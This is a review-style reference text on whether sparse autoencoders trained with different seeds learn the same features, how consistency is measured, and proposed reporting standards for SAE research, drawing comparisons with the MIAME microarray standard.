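If a dictionary lists the features a language model has learned, a second SAE trained on the same activations with a different seed should learn mostly the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only about 30% of latents recurred in a second SAE on Llama 3 8B. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reported a consistency score of 0.80 in *Position*, which argues that researchers should prioritize consistency. These results don't necessarily conflict, because they come from different measures and different SAEs.

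### Matching the latents

An SAE's latents have no natural order, so latent 500 in one dictionary has no particular relation to latent 500 in another. Researchers usually pair latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, which ignores the vectors' lengths.

The simplest method matches each latent in dictionary A to its nearest latent in dictionary B, but several latents in A can then share a match. One-to-one matching prevents this by using the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose latent A1 has similarities of 0.9 with B1 and 0.2 with B2, and A2 has 0.8 with B1 and 0.3 with B2. B1 is the nearest match for both, but one-to-one matching pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, whose similarity is only 0.3.

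The choice rarely matters when the two dictionaries are equally wide. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, reports that the two methods agreed on about 98% of the latents that either counted as matched.

Most studies count a latent as shared if its cosine similarity to its match is at least 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of at most about 46 degrees. This is much higher than chance, since in 768 dimensions a random direction's best match among 16,384 others would typically have a similarity of about 0.15. But 0.7 is a loose standard, because two latents can both match a third while being perpendicular to each other.

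Paulo and Belrose use a stricter rule. They match the dictionaries twice, once by decoder directions and once by encoder directions. A latent counts as shared only if it gets the same partner in both matchings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

*Position* proposes the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), a score without a threshold. It matches the directions of two SAEs one to one and averages the similarity of the matched pairs. The MCC in SynthSAEBench is the same calculation with planted directions in place of the second SAE's. PW-MCC counts opposite directions as a perfect match, although such latents would push an activation in opposite ways.

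An average and a share above a threshold can give very different impressions, as these invented sets of five pairs show:

| Similarities of the matched pairs | PW-MCC | Share of at least 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.90, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.80 | 60% |
| 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80 | 100% |
| 1.00, 1.00, 0.68, 0.66, 0.66 | 0.80 | 40% |

If the encoders disagreed about one of the three closest pairs in the first row, the strict share would fall from 60% to 40%. The drop can be much larger in real SAEs. Jedryszek and Crook applied three measures to the same SAEs, which were trained on images of handwritten digits. The average similarity of nearest matches was 0.48, and 48% of latents had a match above 0.7, but only 1.7% met the strict rule.

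### Why one paper reports 30% and another 0.80

Paulo and Belrose also tested Pythia-160M, the model used in *Position*, which makes the comparison a little easier:

| | 30% strictly shared | 42% strictly shared | PW-MCC of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Llama 3 8B | Pythia-160M | Pythia-160M |
| Site | MLP | MLP | residual stream |
| Width | about 131,000 | 32,768 | 16,384 |

The choice of measure explains part of the gap. Song and colleagues report how many matched pairs fall into each range of similarity, and 83% of the pairs are above 0.58. These counts and the average similarity of 0.80 imply that between roughly half and 83% of latents would pass a threshold of 0.7. Also requiring the encoders to agree could only lower that share.

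Width probably explains some of the rest, because Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in wider dictionaries. Song and colleagues also tried several settings for each design and reported the one with the highest PW-MCC, so 0.80 is closer to a best case than a typical result. The effect of the site is less clear, because MLP latents overlapped more than residual stream latents on GPT-2 and SmolLM but not on Pythia.

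Training length has the opposite effect, because longer training increases overlap and the Pythia SAEs with 42% shared latents were trained on 8 billion tokens, compared with 500 million for those in *Position*. Neither paper varies these choices one at a time between the two set-ups, so how much each contributes is unknown.

The papers' results also differ on which designs are most consistent. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between ReLU SAEs than between TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. They cite earlier studies in which narrower ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 shared over 90% of their latents. In *Position*, by contrast, TopK and BatchTopK had the highest consistency scores.

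The study by Gerasimov and colleagues supports the first ranking. For each latent, they calculated the share of other seeds' dictionaries that contained a match of at least 0.7. They call a latent stable if it recurs in at least 95% of them and unstable if it recurs in at most 5%. These are their results for dictionaries of 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2:

| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
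|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

ReLU SAEs are the most stable here but reconstruct worst. Their low scores in *Position* may come from latents that were rarely active. These latents matched poorly, and PW-MCC weights all latents equally.

Song and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for TopK. They show that two TopK SAEs must learn the same directions if both reconstruct the data perfectly and the data covers enough combinations of latents. Real SAEs don't reconstruct perfectly, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

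The artificial test may reflect a failed training run more than a general weakness of ReLU. With 16 features in 8 dimensions, TopK's directions had an average similarity of 0.97 with the true ones, and ReLU's had 0.63. In so few dimensions, a random direction's best match among 16 others typically has a similarity of nearly 0.7, so the ReLU SAE had learned very little.

### How training changes consistency

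Two studies of layer 3 of Pythia-70M show how much the training set-up can affect the share of latents that have matches in other dictionaries. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with three seeds. With 8,192 latents, a $k$ of 64 and 1 billion tokens, 64% of latents had a match of at least 0.7 in both other dictionaries. In Jedryszek and Crook's ordinary TopK SAEs, with 16,384 latents, fewer than 10% had such a match.

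The extra width seems unlikely to explain all of this difference. Training length has a large effect, at least early on. Among latents that Lim and colleagues could classify as stable or unstable, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after 1 billion. But the unstable share levelled off at about 8% when Gerasimov and colleagues trained for up to 10 billion tokens.

Jedryszek and Crook tried to improve consistency with their penalty on encoder and decoder weights. The strictly shared portion of live latents rose from under 2% to about 35%, but the penalty also killed most of the dictionary, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 latents live at a $k$ of 40. The number of shared latents rose from at most about 330 to about 600. They suspect that the penalty works mainly by selecting a smaller dictionary, but they didn't train an ordinary SAE of that size to check.

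Another approach combines several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of independently trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the latents that recurred most often. After brief training, the new dictionary explained nearly as much variance as the original, and its SAEBench scores changed little. The method's main drawback is that it requires training several SAEs first.

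All of these figures may overstate how repeatable SAEs are. Several of the studies, including those by Lim and colleagues and by Paulo and Belrose, gave every SAE the same activations in the same order, which probably makes the dictionaries easier to match. SAEs in a released suite can also start from the same seed. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope did, so similar latents in two of them are not independent evidence that a feature is real.

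### Which latents recur

Rare latents are less consistent than common ones. In the SAEs from *Position*, the average similarity of matched pairs rose from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most frequent.

Latents without a match can still be meaningful. Paulo and Belrose found one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity well, with a detection score of 0.865, but its similarity to the latent it was paired with in the other dictionary was only 0.10. When they trained nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one dictionary still appeared in none of the other eight.

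Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much stable and unstable latents contribute by switching off randomly chosen stable latents and, separately, four times as many unstable ones. Stable latents were active about 2.4 times as often, so switching off four times as many unstable ones should have more than offset the difference in frequency. Switching off the stable latents still harmed both reconstruction and next-token prediction much more.

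Descriptions of unstable latents often concern spelling, such as words starting with "Tro", while descriptions of stable latents more often concern phrases such as "no longer". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of descriptions of stable ones.

A latent can fail to recur even when both SAEs have found the same part of the activation space. Suppose one SAE represents a three-dimensional region with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another uses (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔). No direction in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so none of the latents match, although both sets span the same space.

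Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2, where the main directions among one dictionary's unstable latents also accounted well for the variation among another's. Some overlap is inevitable, because these latents effectively occupy about 60% of the 768 dimensions, and a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of a typical vector's squared length. The evidence from their artificial data is clearer. Features confined to a shared plane recurred only about a quarter of the time, while the others recurred almost always. The mechanism can therefore cause instability, but it may not cause all the instability in real SAEs.

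Lim and colleagues tried to predict which latents would recur in a second SAE without training one. Their best single predictor was neighbour crowding, a latent's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowding ranked a random stable latent above a random unstable one 82% of the time, compared with 61% for activation frequency. A combination of six statistics reached 87%.

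Crowded latents were more stable than isolated ones, which was unexpected because a crowded region seems to offer more alternative directions. The activations of matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90, while those of a latent and its second-best match were almost uncorrelated, which suggests that crowded latents were not simply matching unrelated neighbours by accident. After an adjustment for the different scales of the statistics, a predictor fitted on Pythia-70M reached 77% accuracy on the same ranking test for GPT-2 small. Someone with a single downloaded dictionary could therefore make a reasonable guess about which latents to trust.

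### Do matched latents have the same effect?

In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested whether removing either of two matched latents changes the model's output similarly. The experiments used the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li subtracted one latent's contribution from the activations, then separately subtracted that of its match in another SAE. A pair passed if the difference between the two output changes was at most half the size of the change from removing the first latent.

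Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and width. No pair passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions.

A formula for the error at the edited layer shows why a similarity of 0.7 is not enough:

$$\text{error} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here $c$ is the similarity of the decoder directions, $\rho$ is the similarity of the latents' values across tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of the overall sizes of those values. For given $c$ and $\rho$, the smallest possible error is $1 - (c\rho)^2$. If $c$ is 0.7, the error is at least 0.51, even when both latents are active on exactly the same tokens. Keeping the error within the limit of 0.25 requires a $c$ of at least 0.87.

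This calculation covers only the edited layer, but it mispredicted the full test's result for at most 1.3% of pairs on the first set of test images. Language models may behave differently. Still, two latents that barely pass the usual threshold contribute noticeably different vectors, so editing one may not have the same effect as editing the other.

### Comparing dictionaries of different widths

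When two dictionaries differ in width, one latent in the narrower dictionary may correspond to several in the wider one. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a wider dictionary, it split into three latents, one each for letters, digits and encoded text. One-to-one matching can't represent such a split. Matching 768 latents to 1,536 this way would also leave half of the wider dictionary unmatched.

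In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) ask whether a dictionary of any width gives a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and atomic. A set is atomic if none of its units breaks down into smaller ones. Differences between dictionaries trained with different seeds are evidence against uniqueness, while comparing dictionaries of different widths tests completeness and atomicity.

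Stitching tests whether a narrower SAE is missing features by moving latents into it from a wider SAE. Latents whose nearest match in the narrow SAE had a similarity below 0.7 usually improved the reconstruction when added, and are called novel. More similar latents tended to make the reconstruction worse because they duplicated information the narrow SAE already represented, so they had to replace the corresponding narrow latents instead.

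In one comparison on GPT-2, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the wider SAE were novel relative to the narrower, 768-latent SAE. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest match in the narrower SAE had a similarity of about 0.3. On inputs where this latent was active, the narrower SAE's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the wider SAE's rose from 2.23 to 2.52.

The number of novel latents depends on the cosine similarity threshold, which Leask and colleagues set at 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma Scope after exploring the data. A narrow latent with direction $\mathbf{p}$ might become $\mathbf{p} + 1.1\mathbf{h}$ in a wide SAE, where $\mathbf{h}$ is a more specific property perpendicular to $\mathbf{p}$. The similarity between the two latents would be 0.67, so the wide one would count as novel at a threshold of 0.7 even though it contains the narrow one.

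Wider SAEs can also combine concepts instead of splitting them. To represent three colours and three shapes, a narrow SAE might use six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and activate two of them on a blue square. A wide SAE can use nine, one for each combination, and activate only one. The sparsity rule favours the second solution, although it adds no information.

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a "meta-SAE" on the 49,152 decoder directions of another SAE. The meta-SAE approximated each direction with about 4 of its 2,304 meta-latents. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents including ones for science, famous people, Germany and words starting with E. A language model given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time.

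The meta-SAE result is good evidence that many latents overlap with simpler concepts, but weaker evidence about how the language model uses them. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the decoder directions, so much of a typical latent's direction is not explained by the meta-latents that supposedly make it up. A model could also use the Einstein direction as a single unit, even if that direction overlaps with the one for "scientist". The meta-latents are no more canonical than other latents, because they too depend on a chosen width and sparsity.

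### A repeatable dictionary can still be wrong

If two dictionaries differ, they can't both be the unique correct list of features, but agreement between them doesn't show that the list is correct. Principal component analysis gives the same directions every time on the same data, yet in Cunningham and colleagues' tests those directions were generally harder to describe than SAE latents.

The same error can also appear across all SAEs trained with different seeds when the training objective favours it. Examples are feature absorption and the mixed latents that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found when L0 was too low.

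Choosing $k$ by consistency could even make such mistakes more likely. *Position* recommends PW-MCC for choosing $k$ because it falls when $k$ is either too low or too high. But on GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of stable latents fell steadily from 62% to 50% as $k$ rose from 32 to 80. Lim and colleagues found that 64% of latents were stable at $k = 64$, 56% at $k = 128$ and only 3% at $k = 256$, where most latents were dead. A researcher following these results would choose the lowest $k$, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's evidence from other models suggests an L0 of around 200.

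A dictionary can also contain the right directions but still score poorly on consistency. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on data with 80 features. The average similarity to the true features was 0.95, but PW-MCC was only 0.77. Spare latents can learn different directions in each run. The two averages also cover different latents, since the first includes only the 80 latents matched to the true features and the second includes all 160.

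Measuring consistency does reveal one failure that automated interpretability scores don't show. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of stable latents fell sharply on the GPT-2 with random weights, even though detection scores could stay high.

### Is a useful dictionary enough?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that researchers should treat a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activation space, not as a complete list of the model's features. Leask and colleagues similarly recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task. On this view, it isn't a problem if different seeds produce different dictionaries, since each can be a sensible way to decompose the same activations.

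Song and colleagues reply that even a useful decomposition is more valuable if it is stable. Researchers put a lot of effort into describing latents, and they can reuse those descriptions for a new SAE only if the same latents recur. Claims about how a model works, or whether it is safe, also need to hold when the SAE is retrained with a different seed.

The consistency a project needs depends on what the researcher wants to claim. If they only want to sort documents with one latent, they can test it on labelled examples, and it doesn't matter whether another SAE would have found it. A claim that the model represents a concept needs more support, so the researcher should check whether SAEs trained with other seeds find the same latent, and test the latent's effect. Consistency matters most for claims that a feature is absent. If a third of a dictionary's latents can be missing from eight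 others, failing to find a latent for deception in one SAE is little evidence that the model has no such feature.

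## Proposals for reporting standards

SAE researchers have not agreed on what to report. Four proposals from 2026 variously call for extra baselines, evidence that fits the claim, more careful inference, or public review that continues after publication. None lists everything a reader needs to compare two dictionaries.

### Baselines for new designs

Korznikov and colleagues address researchers who use standard metrics to argue that a new SAE design learns meaningful features. Their protocol has four steps:

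1. Train the new SAE and their three frozen baselines on the same data with the same settings.
2. Score all four SAEs on every metric that the argument relies on.
3. Use several seeds where feasible.
4. Look at the gap on each metric separately instead of giving a single pass or fail.

The protocol also specifies that the frozen decoder's random starting directions should follow the covariance of real activations, while those of the other two baselines should be uniformly random. The frozen SAEs that failed to learn on layer 16 of Llama-3-8B were JumpReLU SAEs that followed this rule. With uniform directions, the same baseline explained 29% of the variance and reached a single-latent probing accuracy of 68.5%. A researcher who followed the protocol could therefore claim a large improvement over a baseline that had failed to learn. Reporting each baseline's explained variance would expose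 the problem.

### Evidence that fits the claim

Lamsiyah and colleagues rate the evidence for a claim rather than the quality of a paper, because one paper can support one claim well and another badly. Their scheme, slightly shortened, is:

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description fits a latent | Selected texts that activate it | Correct predictions on new active and inactive texts | Difficult inactive texts, and a description that doesn't also fit similar latents |
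| Latents predict or diagnose something | A correlation in the training data | Good results on held-out data, compared with a relevant baseline | Tests on other data, equal supervision for each method, checks for leakage and confounding |
| A latent plays a role in the model's mechanism | Latents that are active together, or an effect without controls | A targeted edit with the predicted effect | Counterfactual texts, controls for reconstruction error, tests of other pathways |
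| Latents can control behaviour | A few successful examples | Improvement over a baseline, with side effects measured | Baselines that select features in the same way, and tests of robustness and persistence |

By this standard, a high automated interpretability score is usually only moderate evidence that a set of descriptions is accurate, because few of the inactive texts are hard to tell apart from active ones.

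The third row requires more than a successful edit. Lamsiyah and colleagues show why with a small example adapted from an argument by Makelov and colleagues (2024). A model's activation has three numbers, and its output is the second plus the third. Input A gives the activation (2, 0, 1) and input B gives (0, 0, 0). The outputs are therefore 1 and 0, and the difference comes entirely from the third number.

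A researcher now copies A's component along the direction (1, 1, 0) into B. B's activation becomes (1, 1, 0) and its output becomes 1, the same as A's. This makes the direction seem to carry the information that the model uses, even though the third number hasn't changed. The edit used A's first number, which the model ignores, to change B's second number, which was originally zero for both inputs. A latent with this direction would pass the intervention test without being part of the model's normal computation. Editing the first and second numbers separately would reveal the mistake.

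### What a result allows a researcher to conclude

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use neuroscientists' decades of experience with similar problems to separate questions that interpretability papers often treat as one.

Suppose a latent is active on French text. A probe can show that the activations contain information about French, but not that the model uses it. Switching the latent off can show that it affects the output, but its role would still be unknown. Knowing the roles of several latents doesn't show how they depend on each other. The researcher should also ask whether a single latent was the right thing to study, and whether the explanation holds under other conditions, such as a different seed. The answers to all these questions depend partly on the choice of measurement.

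Inferring what a component does from evidence that it matters is especially risky. In zebra finches, briefly silencing one brain region immediately disrupts singing, but permanently damaging it disrupts singing only temporarily. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits that receive the region's signals. In language models, later components can partly compensate when a researcher removes an attention head. An edit can therefore make a component look more or less important than it is.

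Hu and colleagues consider SAE features underdetermined as mechanisms because an SAE's decomposition of the activations isn't unique. Their principles help identify unsupported steps in an argument but don't specify how much evidence is enough. Lamsiyah and colleagues name tests in their scheme, which makes it easier to apply.

### Review after publication

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) argues for a public platform where review stays open indefinitely. It cites two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network, and a third that found both were partly right but hard to compare because their methods differed. On the platform, researchers could post replications, failed experiments or an objection to a single plot. The community would turn the most useful points into guidelines, attach the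 evidence for each, and keep revising them.

Another proposal is software that tracks which claims depend on which. If SCR, an SAE metric, turned out to be unreliable, for example, the software could flag every ranking that relied on it.

One of their examples concerns the SAEs that Heap and colleagues trained on untrained language models. Part of the debate about this work took place on X, where the researcher Samuel Marks wrote that others had already done the experiment at least three times. Such results are easy to miss, so someone might repeat the experiment again.

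Lan and colleagues suggest that researchers who use SAEs should check whether a latent misses cases because of absorption, whether it recurs when they retrain the SAE, and how the results compare with those from random models. They also suggest that researchers should share their datasets, thresholds, interventions and code in a structured form that lets an auditor recompute the statistics.

An ordinary paper resolved the disagreement in the opening case, so the case is weaker support for a new platform than it seems. The platform might have resolved it sooner, and would give researchers a place to share small results. But it needs active users, and Lan and colleagues concede that they haven't recruited any yet.

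### The microarray precedent

Lan and colleagues cite three standards from other fields: GRADE for medical evidence, High Integrity C++ for software, and MIAME for microarrays. MIAME is the closest to what SAE research lacks. Microarrays measure the activity of thousands of genes at once, and in the early 2000s researchers began to worry about how to interpret the data and compare studies.

MIAME (Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment), published in 2001, listed what researchers should report: the raw data, the normalised data, the laboratory and data-processing methods, and descriptions of the samples, the experimental design and the array. It did not specify a file format.

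Journals adopted MIAME quickly. The society behind it persuaded *Nature*, *The Lancet* and *Cell* to require it in 2002, according to *Key Challenges and Opportunities Associated with the Use of In Vitro Models*. A smaller journal followed in February 2003, announcing its policy in the editorial *On the MIAME Standards and Central Repositories of Microarray Data* (Oliver, 2003). The journal exempted studies that used a microarray only to pick out a few genes for closer analysis, and it was less strict about putting data in a public repository. In *Submission of Microarray Data to Public Repositories*, Ball, Brazma and colleagues (2004) then called on all scientific journals to require public deposit too. By 2009, most scientific journals required MIAME, according to *Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment (MIAME)* (Brazma, 2009).

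Authors complied much less consistently. When a journal editorial described depositing raw data as "routine", Ochsner and colleagues (2008), in *Much room for improvement in deposition rates of expression microarray datasets*, checked the 2007 issues of 20 journals. *Recall and bias of retrieving gene expression microarray datasets through PubMed identifiers* reports that 186 of the 397 studies they found (47%) had public data. Piwowar (2011), in *Who Shares?*, searched automatically for data from 11,603 articles. The share with data in a good repository rose from under 5% in 2001 to between 30% and 35% in 2007–2009. Correcting for datasets that the search missed raises the figure for recent studies to about 45%. The rise came after MIAME appeared, but these figures don't show how much of it MIAME caused.

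*Repeatability of published microarray gene expression analyses* describes how two teams tried to reproduce one table or figure from each of 18 articles published in *Nature Genetics* in 2005 and 2006. They reproduced two in principle and six in part, and failed with ten, mainly because the data weren't available. Discrepancies usually came from incomplete descriptions of the data or its processing.

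By February 2014, only 8 of the 48 studies covered in *Evaluation of Gene Expression Classification Studies* had stored both raw and processed data. Most also gave too little information about normalisation to analyse its effect. Similarly, SAE papers often don't report activation scaling.

Repositories can at least show where reporting is incomplete. EMBL-EBI, the European institute that runs the ArrayExpress repository, scored datasets imported from an American repository for MIAME compliance. *NeuroTransDB* reports that scores for Alzheimer's datasets in ArrayExpress clustered around 4 out of 5 in December 2014, which means many were nearly but not fully compliant.

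Papers can comply fully with a reporting standard and still omit results needed to compare them. *Comparative meta-analysis of transcriptomic studies in spinal muscular atrophy* points out that MIAME and its successor for sequencing data require methods but don't specify which results to present or in what form. Only some of the studies it compared gave lists of genes with effect sizes and p-values. An SAE standard that required explained variance but not the formula would have the same fault.

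### A one-page record for a dictionary

The record below was compiled for this reference and is not a published standard. The last column lists the proposals that support each entry. Some details, such as the excluded tokens and the inference threshold, were added because of problems described in earlier sections rather than taken from the proposals.

| Entry | What to state | Support |
|---|---|---|
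| Model and site | Model and checkpoint, layer, position before or after the layer's output, any changes to the weights | Korznikov and colleagues; Lan and colleagues |
| Data | Text, number of tokens, context length and excluded tokens, for both training and evaluation | Korznikov and colleagues; Lan and colleagues |
| Scale convention | Centring, scaling rule and constant, decoder lengths | Lamsiyah and colleagues |
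| Sparsity rule | Width, rule, $k$ or $\lambda$, whether latents can be negative, inference threshold, measured L0 | Korznikov and colleagues; Lamsiyah and colleagues |
| Code version | Library, version or commit, settings file | Lan and colleagues |
| Metric definitions | Formula, the error and variance before division, benchmark version and settings | Korznikov and colleagues; Lan and colleagues |
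| Seeds | Number of training and evaluation seeds, spread of the scores | Korznikov and colleagues; Lan and colleagues |
| Baselines | Frozen SAEs and the best simple method for the task, with their scores | Korznikov and colleagues; Lamsiyah and colleagues |

Authors should explain any field they leave blank in an SAE record. In their database of studies, Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish between details they didn't extract, tests that a paper explicitly left out, and questions that don't apply. SAE records could use similar labels, because readers who see a blank under "seeds" can't tell whether the authors trained once or forgot to report the number.

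### Two papers with the same score

Suppose that two invented papers both report "explained variance 80% at L0 60". Their records look like this:

| Entry | Paper A | Paper B |
|---|---|---|
| Model and site | Gemma-2-2B, after layer 12 | Gemma-2-2B, "layer 12" |
| Data | 500 million tokens of web text; evaluation without start markers | 500 million tokens of web text |
| Scale convention | One constant for the dataset, decoder vectors of length one | blank |
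| Sparsity rule | BatchTopK, 16,384 latents, L0 measured with the inference threshold | JumpReLU, 65,536 latents |
| Code version | Library and version | Library only |
| Metric definitions | Centred, summed over tokens before dividing | "Explained variance" |
| Seeds | 3 | blank |
| Baselines | Frozen decoder, 55% | blank |

The missing formula alone prevents the comparison. If B divided by the average squared norm of the activations instead of their variance, its error is 20% of that average. If the mean activation accounts for half of that average, the variance is the other half, and B's score under A's formula is 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 60%.

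L0 is uncertain too, because B doesn't describe its evaluation text. Suppose B used 128-token texts whose start markers activate 5,000 latents each, as in the earlier example. For the average over all 128 tokens to be 60, the other 127 would have to activate about 21 latents each. B's SAE would then be much sparser than A's on ordinary text.

The missing scale convention does less harm, unless B rescaled each token separately.

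If B's authors released the weights, a reader could fill some of the gaps:

| Missing from paper B | What the weights make possible |
|---|---|
| Decoder lengths and thresholds | Read them from the file |
| Position in the residual stream | Run the SAE before and after layer 12; the error is usually lower at the right site |
| Scale convention | Try raw and scaled activations and compare the errors |
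| Formula and evaluation text | Measure both SAEs again with one formula on one text |
| Library version | Usually nothing, unless the file records it |
| Seeds and baselines | Nothing; someone has to train more SAEs |

The original formula no longer matters once the reader has measured both SAEs in the same way. Suppose the new measurement gives A 80% at an L0 of 60 and B 62% at an L0 of 23. Both scores now use the same formula, but the SAEs differ in sparsity, so the reader still needs SAEs trained at other L0 values to see which design reconstructs better. Even at equal L0, the designs would be hard to compare because B has four times as many latents. Without more seeds, a small difference between these two dictionaries would be weak evidence about BatchTopK and JumpReLU in general.

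### Objections to standards

**A completed checklist does not guarantee complete reporting.** Korznikov and colleagues included a checklist from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in their paper. They answered "yes" to the question about error bars and wrote that their appendix gives means and standard deviations for all metrics. But elsewhere they note that the interpretability score comes from a single run and that their main comparisons across L0 values used one seed. They also answered "yes" to giving all training details, but their list leaves out activation scaling and the library version.

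A record that requires values is harder to fill in carelessly than one that requires only "yes" or "no", but it can't show whether a value was a good choice. Lan and colleagues describe a hypothetical audit in which a study of a medical model passes checks on its data, its baselines and a small reproduction. The study still fails because it measured success by the probability of one answer, and several supposedly important components have almost no effect on a better measure. They therefore want guidelines to be only one part of an evaluation. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against applying every control as an "undifferentiated checklist" and recommend choosing controls that suit the claim.

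Early standards can tie a young field to its current methods. A standard written in 2023 might have required an L1 coefficient, which a TopK SAE doesn't have. Lan and colleagues reply that guidelines should be minimal and open to revision, and that general methods such as steering last longer than particular tools. A requirement to report "the sparsity rule and its settings" would still have applied after the move from L1 to TopK. A standard would be harder to preserve if researchers stopped treating single latents as the basic unit, because entries such as L0 might then need replacing. A similar change happened when sequencing arrived, and the group behind MIAME wrote a new standard.

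Researchers may optimise whatever a standard requires them to report. If journals expected a high SAEBench score, designers would have a reason to tune SAEs to the benchmark's few hundred concepts. The record sets no passing score, which reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it. Lan and colleagues recommend testing on unfamiliar data and checking for leaks from the test set, and they point to MIB, whose leaderboards use private test data. Researchers could also make baselines look worse than they should. Korznikov and colleagues require the same settings for the new SAE and the frozen baselines, but researchers could choose settings that suit the new SAE.

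**More seeds cost more computing time.** The protocol by Korznikov and colleagues requires at least four SAEs at each L0 value tested, and each of theirs took about 12 hours to train:

| Experiment | Training runs | Time on one A100 |
|---|---|---|
| One L0 value, one seed | 4 | 2 days |
| Five L0 values, one seed | 20 | 10 days |
| Five L0 values, three seeds at one of them | 28 | 14 days |
| Five L0 values, three seeds at each | 60 | 30 days |

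Repeating the whole experiment with three seeds triples the computing time, which may be more than a small group can manage. Using three seeds at a single L0 value adds only 40%, and Korznikov and colleagues did roughly this. The repeated runs show how much the scores vary at that value, although the variation may differ at others. Using smaller SAEs would also reduce the computing time. Most of the record requires no computing time.

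### What has been adopted

The NeurIPS checklist is the clearest example of a requirement that already affects SAE papers. It covers training settings, error bars, computing resources and access to code. Authors must give readers a reasonable way to reproduce or verify their results, but they don't have to release code, and reviewers can't normally reject a paper for leaving it out. The questions are about machine learning in general, so authors can satisfy them without stating their scale convention or their formula for explained variance.

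Some SAE libraries automatically save training settings with the weights, which already covers part of the record. The four papers don't name any library, model hub, workshop or conference that has adopted their proposals, though researchers may be using them informally. Korznikov and colleagues plan to release code for their three baselines, and Lan and colleagues hope to test interest in their platform through surveys and workshops.
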